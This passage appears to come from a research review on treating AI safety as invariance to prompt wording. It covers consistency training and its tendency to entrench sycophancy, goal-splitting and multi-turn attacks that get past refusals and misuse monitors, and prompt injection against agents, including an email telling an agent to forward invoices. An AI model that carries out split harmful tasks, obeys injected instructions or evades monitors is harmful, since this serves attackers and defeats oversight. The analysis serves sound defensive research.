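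The symmetric penalty's poor result is consistent with the derivation, but that doesn't prove that the derivation explains it. The scores average over all kinds of prompt, so they don't show whether the anchors got worse. The mechanism also needs a large λ, at least 0.17 for the simple two-form objective given the size of the rewards in this experiment. Wang and colleagues set λ to 0.0008 for the anchored version. If they used a similar value for the symmetric version, something else must have caused the poor result.

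A separate experiment gives better evidence that the anchor matters. Wang and colleagues replaced the judge of open-ended safety responses with a crude rule that gave full marks for phrases such as "I am sorry". The model learned to satisfy the rule with or without the anchor, but a proper judge scored it badly without the anchor and much better with it.

#### What independent failures would give

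GPT-5.2 was correct on 85.05% of prompts but only 26.47% of groups. Independent failures could account for much of the gap. With m versions per intent, they would give a group-level accuracy of 0.8505ᵐ, which is 44.5% for five versions and 27.4% for eight.

Wang and colleagues don't state how many versions each group has, but the results imply at least five if the groups are equal in size. GPT-5.2 failed on at least one prompt in 73.53% of the groups. With only four prompts per group, it would have failed on at least 18.4% of all prompts, but it failed on only 14.95%. With eight per group, 73.53% is almost exactly what independent failures would give. So GPT-5.2 may have no special weakness beyond failing on about one prompt in seven, with the failures spread over many intents.

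The anchored model, by contrast, had a group-level accuracy of 60.78%. If its failures were independent, that figure would be 53% with five versions or 37% with eight. Its per-prompt accuracy is only three points higher than GPT-5.2's, but its failures are concentrated on fewer intents, as one would expect if training had made its behaviour depend less on the form of the prompt.

### When the model's own answer is the problem

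An anchor helps only if the model behaves well on it. Suppose a model gives bad answers to 60% of plain prompts and 40% of changed ones. Training it to treat the changed prompts like the plain ones will raise the rate of bad answers on changed prompts to 60%.

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* tests this danger on a large scale. Africa and Mani trained 108 versions of open models to have a known fault. They then trained each faulty model further, either on answers it generated by one of seven consistency methods or by matching its internal states. Across 602 runs, they compared how often the models misbehaved before and after this further training. For the two methods that Irpan and colleagues used, the average changes in percentage points were as follows.

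| Fault | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws in how a task is scored | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| General misbehaviour after training on narrow bad advice | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Relying on a misleading cue | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 | +10.0 |

The first two faults became less common in at least 95% of runs. Sycophancy became less common in only 10% of ACT runs and 35% of BCT runs, although chance could explain the BCT result. The results for misleading cues were also too variable to be conclusive.

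These results are compatible with those of Irpan and colleagues, whose models were mostly not sycophantic on plain questions, so their answers to those questions could serve as good training targets. Africa and Mani's models were already sycophantic, and the answers they were trained to copy were often sycophantic too.

#### Why some faults grow and others shrink

The other five methods don't rely on pairs of prompts. For example, one generates several answers and keeps the one the model is most confident in, and another has the model revise its own draft. For methods that select the highest-scoring answer, Africa and Mani prove that selection makes misbehaviour more common if η(s), the probability that an answer with score s is bad, rises with s, and less common if it falls. When η rises with s, choosing from more candidates increases misbehaviour further.

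In practice, η was nearly flat, and keeping a single answer without selection often worked as well as choosing among sixteen. So the selection rule can't explain most of the changes. Africa and Mani attribute them mainly to a shift in the kind of text the model learns from.

Sycophancy seems to be an exception. Training on a single answer to each prompt, without scoring or revision, lowered its rate by 0.7 points, while having the model revise its drafts raised it by 7.8 points. Africa and Mani suggest that this is because sycophancy is a stable habit, with answers that follow similar patterns of agreement and praise, whereas attempts to exploit a scoring system vary widely. When they compared training answers from a small and a large model, the differences were about ten times greater for exploiting the scoring than for sycophancy. If so, training for consistency would strengthen whichever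 behaviour is already most regular, whether good or bad.

They also found that consistency training unexpectedly made the faulty models less safe. On StrongREJECT, which scores responses to harmful requests from 0 to 1, the models' average rose from 0.003 to 0.113. The score rose in 489 of 494 runs. The training was aimed at other behaviour, so a developer who tested only that behaviour would have missed the change.

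These were artificial models, and ordinary chat training seems to offer some protection. Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in Llama models without chat training, while the average change in the instruction-tuned versions was −0.2 points.

Africa and Mani recommend correcting stable faults such as sycophancy before starting consistency training, and repeating safety tests afterwards, especially if the model's size changes. They also warn against assuming that more candidate answers make training safer. Irpan and colleagues avoided the main danger by keeping only requests that the model had originally refused. With such a filter, consistency training still needs a person or program to judge which original answers are good.

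### Consistency outside the chat model

Developers can also train a guard model to give paraphrases of a text the same safety score. *Guarding the Meaning* found that pulling every paraphrase towards the mean or median score could make a guard less safe, so it used a target that accounts for skew in the scores. This training doesn't change the chat model, but someone has to generate and check the paraphrases. If a paraphrase has lost the harmful meaning, the guard learns to score a harmless text the same as a harmful one.

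Semantic smoothing requires no training. The system rewrites each incoming prompt several times, has the model respond to every version, and follows the majority. If the model has an independent 70% chance of refusing each of five versions, most of its responses will be refusals 84% of the time. If the chance is 30%, most will be refusals only 16% of the time. Voting therefore strengthens whatever the model usually does. It helps against an attack that works only in one precise wording, but not against one that still works when paraphrased. Five rewrites and five responses also take about ten model calls instead of one, and a rewrite may lose a detail that an honest user needs.

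### Gains on rewrites the model hasn't seen

If a trained model refuses a harmful request whose wording was absent from its training data, it may be responding to the purpose of the request, or it may have learned to refuse requests with unusual wording. The invariance view is correct only if the first explanation is, and attack success rates alone can't distinguish the two.

Harmless requests worded like jailbreaks can show whether a model has become more suspicious in general. After BCT, Gemma 3 27B resisted most jailbreaks and still answered 89.4% of the harmless prompts that imitated them, so general suspicion can explain only a small part of its improvement. Suspicion could explain more of Gemini 2.5 Flash's improvement, because its answer rate on such prompts fell by 25 points. Han and colleagues' capability tests can't rule out suspicion in their models, because mathematics problems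 don't show whether a model still answers harmless role-plays. Wang and colleagues' safety problems are based on AdvBench's harmful requests, so suspicion could explain some of the gain there too.

Wang and colleagues also found that anchored training brought their model's internal states for different versions of the same problem closer together. Their average distance from the group's centre fell from 86.5 to 71.5. This measurement doesn't show whether different problems stayed as far apart as before, so it isn't good evidence of invariance on its own.

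Gautam and colleagues provide some of the clearest evidence that the effect can extend beyond the exact wording used in training. They started with three models that behaved well by default but often gave reckless answers when a particular instruction was present. With it, 28.9% to 40.4% of answers were unacceptable, depending on the model. BCT on at most 200 of each model's own well-behaved answers brought this rate close to zero. In the models trained on reckless sports advice, it also kept the rate at 3% or less for paraphrases of the instruction unseen in training. The same amount of ordinary training helped much less. But a bluntly malicious instruction still had some effect on models trained on bad medical or financial advice.

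These gains mostly concern new examples of the kinds of change used in training. Han and colleagues' attacker could invent new stories, but the model had also been trained on stories and scenarios, and the study left out ciphers. Wei and colleagues attribute encoded jailbreaks to abilities that safety training doesn't cover, which is a reason to expect problems with ciphers. Translation is just as uncertain, since a model can't extend its refusals to Tajik if it barely distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones in that language.

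Consistency training therefore supports invariance as a goal for training more than as a definition of robustness. The same drop in attack success would count as an improvement even if only harmful output mattered. On the invariance view, the same training should also reduce mistaken refusals of harmless requests in unusual forms. Researchers could test this by training a model on harmful and harmless requests rewritten in some ways, such as role-play, and testing it on both kinds of request rewritten in other ways, such as translation. If jailbreaks and mistaken refusals both became less common, greater caution couldn't explain the result.

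## Attacks in which the intent does not stay fixed

In most of the studies so far, each prompt contained a whole request. The invariance condition compares the model's behaviour on g(z, c) and g(z, c′), which makes sense only if both prompts express the intent z. But an attacker can spread an aim over many requests, reveal it late, or write a request that appears to have a different aim. With agents, the harmful instruction may not come from the user.

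### Goals split into harmless parts

Someone planning a fraud might ask for a polite business letter, a spreadsheet formula and an explanation of how banks handle complaints. Nearly everyone who sends these requests has an innocent purpose, and each prompt shows only that purpose. A model that writes the letter for everybody, in every language and style, satisfies the invariance condition. Its outputs are harmless, so it also meets the rule against harmful output.

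Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, showed that attackers can also divide a harmful task between models. In their automated version, a weak model wrote harmless tasks for a stronger one and used the answers to complete the harmful task. Such combinations produced hacking scripts and manipulative tweets much more often than either model did alone. Jones and colleagues concluded that even a perfectly aligned model can enable misuse without producing a malicious output.

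Splitting can work well against models that resist jailbreaks. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) wrote 50 multiple-choice biology questions that safety-trained models refused and weak models got wrong. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of them correctly when asked directly, mostly because it refused. It answered 18.7% correctly under the best of four jailbreaks and 50.6% when the questions were split. Guessing accounts for some of the correct answers, and for several less guarded models a jailbreak did at least as well as splitting. But the GPT-5 result suggests that a developer could make a model much more consistent across rewrites and still leave it vulnerable to splitting.

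Agents show the same weakness. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) gave seven agents 253 harmful tasks, such as falsifying records, first whole and then split into an average of six parts. They cleared the conversation after each part, so each part reached the agent as a new request. Six of the agents refused 88.3–96.4% of the whole tasks, but refused one or more parts in only 5.5–16.6% of the split ones. These six fully completed at most 2.8% of the whole tasks and 42.7–68.3% of the split ones.

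Refusals fell partly because the researchers built the tasks to divide into harmless parts. Three guard models labelled about 97% of the parts benign when shown them in isolation. The completion rates are more informative, since they show that the agents' work added up to the harmful result. A weak model with its refusals removed completed none of the whole tasks, which suggests that the attacker needed a capable agent. However, Kothamasu and colleagues didn't try the weak model on the separate parts, which may be easier.

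No test on single prompts can reveal this problem, because each prompt deserves the answer it gets.

### Linking requests across accounts

The natural extension is to apply invariance to all the prompts a person sends, x = (s₁, …, s_k). The model, or the system around it, should treat x as it would treat a single prompt that stated the combined aim. This requires the provider to know which prompts belong together.

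The easiest case is an attacker who uses one account. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues measured detection by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful item a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. Llama Guard scored 0.71 on single jailbreak prompts but 0.60 on single parts of split questions. Training it on examples of both attacks raised these figures to 0.89 and 0.76.

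The researchers then kept up to 30 of the most suspicious prompts from each user's history and had a model judge them together. Judging users rather than single prompts raised the AUC from 0.76 to 0.79 for the retrained Llama Guard and from 0.71 to 0.86 for the larger Llama 3 70B. Attackers could still cause many more false alarms by mixing in harmless requests. The method also assumes that the provider can trace every request to one stable account.

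Real attackers may spread an attack across several sessions or accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) cites a campaign against about thirty targets in which attackers gave Claude Code small tasks that looked like defensive security work. Anthropic later identified the campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions. The paper's monitor tries to do this as requests arrive. It scores each request for suspicion and groups it with similar requests from other accounts. When a group accumulates enough suspicion, a language model reads its most suspicious requests together.

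They hid split cyberattacks among harmless conversations and compared this monitor with a standard one that reads a single conversation at a time.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught (%) | Harmless conversations refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0 | 2.72 |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2 | 2.35–3.09 |
| 100 | Standard | 55 | 1.47 |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8 | 1.47 |

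The improvement is modest, and both monitors did worse with more harmless traffic. Even at the 1.47% rate in the last row, a monitor that saw 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones would refuse about 400 harmless conversations, more than the total number of harmful ones. A popular assistant's traffic probably contains a far smaller share of attacks than this. Brown and colleagues accept that their method doesn't solve the problem.

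Unexpectedly, the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variants of the same attack across different accounts. Someone who tries twenty rewrites of one request may eventually find one that works, but the twenty attempts are evidence of their purpose. A test that scores each rewrite separately leaves out this evidence.

There is a limit to what requests alone can show. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, studies groups of accounts that copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers. The subject is different, but one of the proofs applies to any coordinated campaign. Suppose that in a share π of ordinary weeks, some innocent group of accounts behaves exactly as the campaign would. A monitor that catches the campaign with probability q will also flag the innocent group with probability q. Ordinary weeks therefore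 produce false alarms at a rate of at least πq. If the provider tolerates a rate of at most α, then

q ≤ α / π

If α is 1% and such a group appears in 10% of weeks, no monitor can catch the campaign more than 10% of the time. Khilar also found this confusion in simulations, where customers who were only benchmarking the model from several accounts set off one detector in 79–80% of weeks, about as often as real copying did.

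Invariance over accounts therefore requires evidence from outside the prompts, such as payment details or verified identities. Partial evidence can be very useful. Khilar assumed that a provider had already identified 30% of a campaign's accounts, and recovered 96–100% of the campaign by comparing those accounts' requests with everyone else's, although this test used thresholds chosen with hindsight. Even a perfect record of accounts wouldn't be enough if the attacker sent some of the parts to another company's model or to one they ran privately.

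### Aims that emerge during a conversation

A user asks which foods are poisonous to dogs, then how soon a dog would show symptoms, and then remarks that the neighbour's dog barks all night. A worried owner could have asked the first two questions, and a good model would answer them. The remark changes what those questions appear to be for, but the model has already answered them and can't withdraw the information.

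A better definition could cover much of the problem of shifting intent. Intent already depends on what the request and its setting show, and the setting includes the earlier conversation. On this reading, a model should treat a request reached in small steps as it would treat the same request with all the background given at once. Researchers can test this by comparing the model's response to the last turn of a conversation with its response to a single prompt that contains the same information.

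Single-prompt tests are a poor guide to behaviour in conversations. In *Proprietary Problems*, a Cisco study, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models with 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks in which the attacker could adapt. Single prompts succeeded 2.19% to 64.91% of the time, depending on the model, and multi-turn attacks succeeded 7.89% to 88.30% of the time. GPT-5.4's rate rose from 2.74% to 24.68% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 18.10% to 73.35%. But the rates for all three Amazon Nova models were 26 to 35 percentage points lower in conversations.

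These figures show that the two kinds of test rank models differently, but not how much the conversation itself mattered, because Conley and Chang compared two collections of attacks rather than the same goals in both kinds of test. They also chose prompts partly for their difficulty and tested models without the filters that a finished product might have. In some attacks, the aim didn't emerge gradually because the attacker just rephrased a request after a refusal, which ordinary invariance already covers.

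When the definition is extended to whole conversations, it can apply only to the intent that is evident so far. If an innocent conversation and a harmful one have the same first five turns, the model must behave the same way on those turns, since it can't know what comes next. Someone therefore has to decide when the turns so far give enough evidence of harmful intent.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) measured how well monitors make that decision. Its benchmark has about 6,200 simulated conversations between users and agents, some with goals split over several turns. Each harmful conversation has a marked harm window, which runs from the agent's first commitment to anything harmful until it carries out the final goal. A monitor got credit only if its first warning fell inside the window.

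The monitors did very well by the usual measure. One that read the whole conversation but judged only the agent's latest action had an AUC of 0.95 on split goals. With false alarms limited to 10% of harmless conversations, it flagged 94% of the harmful ones. But its first warning fell inside the window in only 43%, and monitors of this type ranged from 33% to 50%.

Nearly all the badly timed warnings came too early, often at a preparatory step. An early warning still stops the attack, so the low timing scores are less worrying than they may seem. But early warnings also flag people who take the same preparatory steps for innocent reasons, and a 10% false-alarm rate is already far too high for most services.

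Pramod and colleagues also made versions in which the agent refused as soon as the harmful request appeared. On most of the models they tested, the monitors still flagged 28–48% of these conversations. These flags are mistakes if the monitor exists only to stop harmful actions, though a company might still want to know about the user.

The right moment is uncertain. Language models marked the start of each window on the split goals, and when two models marked the same 40 conversations, they chose exactly the same message in 67.5% of them. A definition over conversations would need a more reliable way to tell when a harmful purpose has become visible.

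### Requests altered to read as legitimate

Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, distinguish their attack from rewording. They argue that earlier jailbreaks leave the harmful intent in the request and distract the model from it, whereas their attack makes the request read as an innocent question. When they asked four models what the user wanted, the models chose general knowledge for 94–99% of the altered requests, although they recognised almost all the originals as harmful.

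As with Golchin and Wetter's rewrites, answering the altered request is a failure of invariance only if a reader could still see the harmful purpose. The models' verdicts don't show whether one could, because a careful person might notice what the models missed. Researchers would have to show people the altered request without the original and ask what the sender probably wants. If people see nothing harmful, the request falls outside the definition, and only the attacker knows its connection to the original.

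In that case, the right response depends on everyone who might send the request. Let p be the share of senders who mean harm, b the benefit of a full answer to an honest sender, and d the damage it does when it goes to a dishonest one. A full answer does more good than harm on average if (1 − p)b > pd, which is the same as

p < b / (b + d)

If the damage is 999 times the benefit, the model should give a full answer only if fewer than one sender in 1,000 means harm. For a question about dog food, the damage is so small that almost any proportion of harmful senders is acceptable. The prompt doesn't state the damage, the benefit or the proportion of harmful senders, so testers can't derive the right behaviour from its wording.

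A definition could cover these attacks by requiring the model to give the same treatment to all requests that would yield the same dangerous information, whatever purpose they show. But that definition would be much closer to output-based safety than to preserving intent. It would also require the model to withhold some details from honest people whose requests give no cause for suspicion.

### Instructions from documents and other parties

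An agent reads emails, web pages and files as it works, and any of them can contain instructions. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the day's email, and one message contains an instruction to forward every invoice to an unknown address. This attack is called prompt injection. The user and the author of the message have different intents, so a rule that the agent should preserve "the intent" must specify whose intent.

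The intent to preserve is most naturally the user's, but an agent completely invariant to text written by others would be useless. A user who asks it to book the hotel named in an email wants a different booking if the email names a different hotel, and a user who asks it to follow a manual wants it to obey instructions that somebody else wrote.

Pramod and colleagues' results show why the text alone isn't enough. On prompt injections, monitors that judged the agent's actions given the whole conversation reached an AUC of 0.99, while one that judged the conversation's content scored 0.52, little better than guessing. Content is a poor guide in this benchmark because the harmless conversations also contained injected instructions, which the agent had ignored. This design is sensible, since receiving a malicious email isn't misconduct. However, all the injections were of one well-known type,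 so the 0.99 doesn't show how well the monitors would detect new kinds of attack.

#### Authority granted and authority used

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that developers have wrongly applied methods meant for harmful text to agents. They say that the harm in a dangerous text lies in the text itself, so a model can learn to recognise and withhold it. The harm in an action lies in the relation between the authority the action uses and the authority the user granted. Deleting an account is routine if its owner asked for that and a disaster if the owner asked for a summary. With auth(a) for the authority that action a uses and A for the authority granted, an action stays within bounds if

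auth(a) ⊆ A

Li and Zhao call this restraint. They also require competence, meaning that the agent does what the user wanted, and resistance, meaning that no malicious request or injected instruction controls it. A refusal rate can't measure restraint. Suppose one agent tidies a folder of photos with access to that folder alone, and another does it with access to the whole account. Both finish the job without refusing, but only the first keeps to what the user allowed.

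They cite earlier experiments in which training against injections backfired. One trained model carried out 78% of a set of unauthorised account deletions that lacked the usual warning signs, while the original model refused the example they describe. Trained models also failed at the first step of 47–77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the original. Even without an attacker or any such training, agents used only the authority a task needed in fewer than 15% of requests.

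Li and Zhao conclude that training can't make a model's actions safe, because the model never sees the grant. They want a separate program to check every action against the grant before it takes effect, then allow the action, narrow it or ask a person.

The conclusion about training is too strong. A developer can state the grant in the prompt, and users often make clear what they do and don't want. The experiments show that some existing defences fail, but they don't show that no training could work. The case for an outside check is stronger, since a persuasive email can mislead a model but can't change a permission that another program enforces.

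This suggests a better rule for agents than invariance to outside text. Let u be the user's instructions, m the material from other people, and a(u, m) the action the agent takes. The rule is then

auth(a(u, m)) ⊆ A for every m

The action may vary with m, so the agent can still book whichever hotel the email names. Like the output-based definition, this one sets a limit that must hold for every input, but the limit depends on what the user allowed. Researchers can test it by changing the documents while keeping the user's request and permissions fixed.

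The system would first have to know what the user has authorized, and users rarely spell this out. "Sort out my inbox" might or might not include permission to delete old messages. The system must also track who wrote each instruction as text passes through several tools, and decide how much authority an agent can give to other agents working for it. Li and Zhao list these as open problems.

The rule also gives little protection when the user is the attacker. In Kothamasu and colleagues' tests, the person who wanted the harmful result also gave the instructions, so an agent could stay within what the user had authorised at every step and still complete the attack. Li and Zhao's resistance requirement covers malicious requests in principle, but applying it means judging the user's intent again. A company can limit the damage by letting people grant only the authority they hold themselves.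 A clerk who isn't allowed to edit the audit log then can't authorise an agent to edit it. However, an administrator who is allowed to edit the log can still ask for a dishonest change one harmless-looking step at a time.
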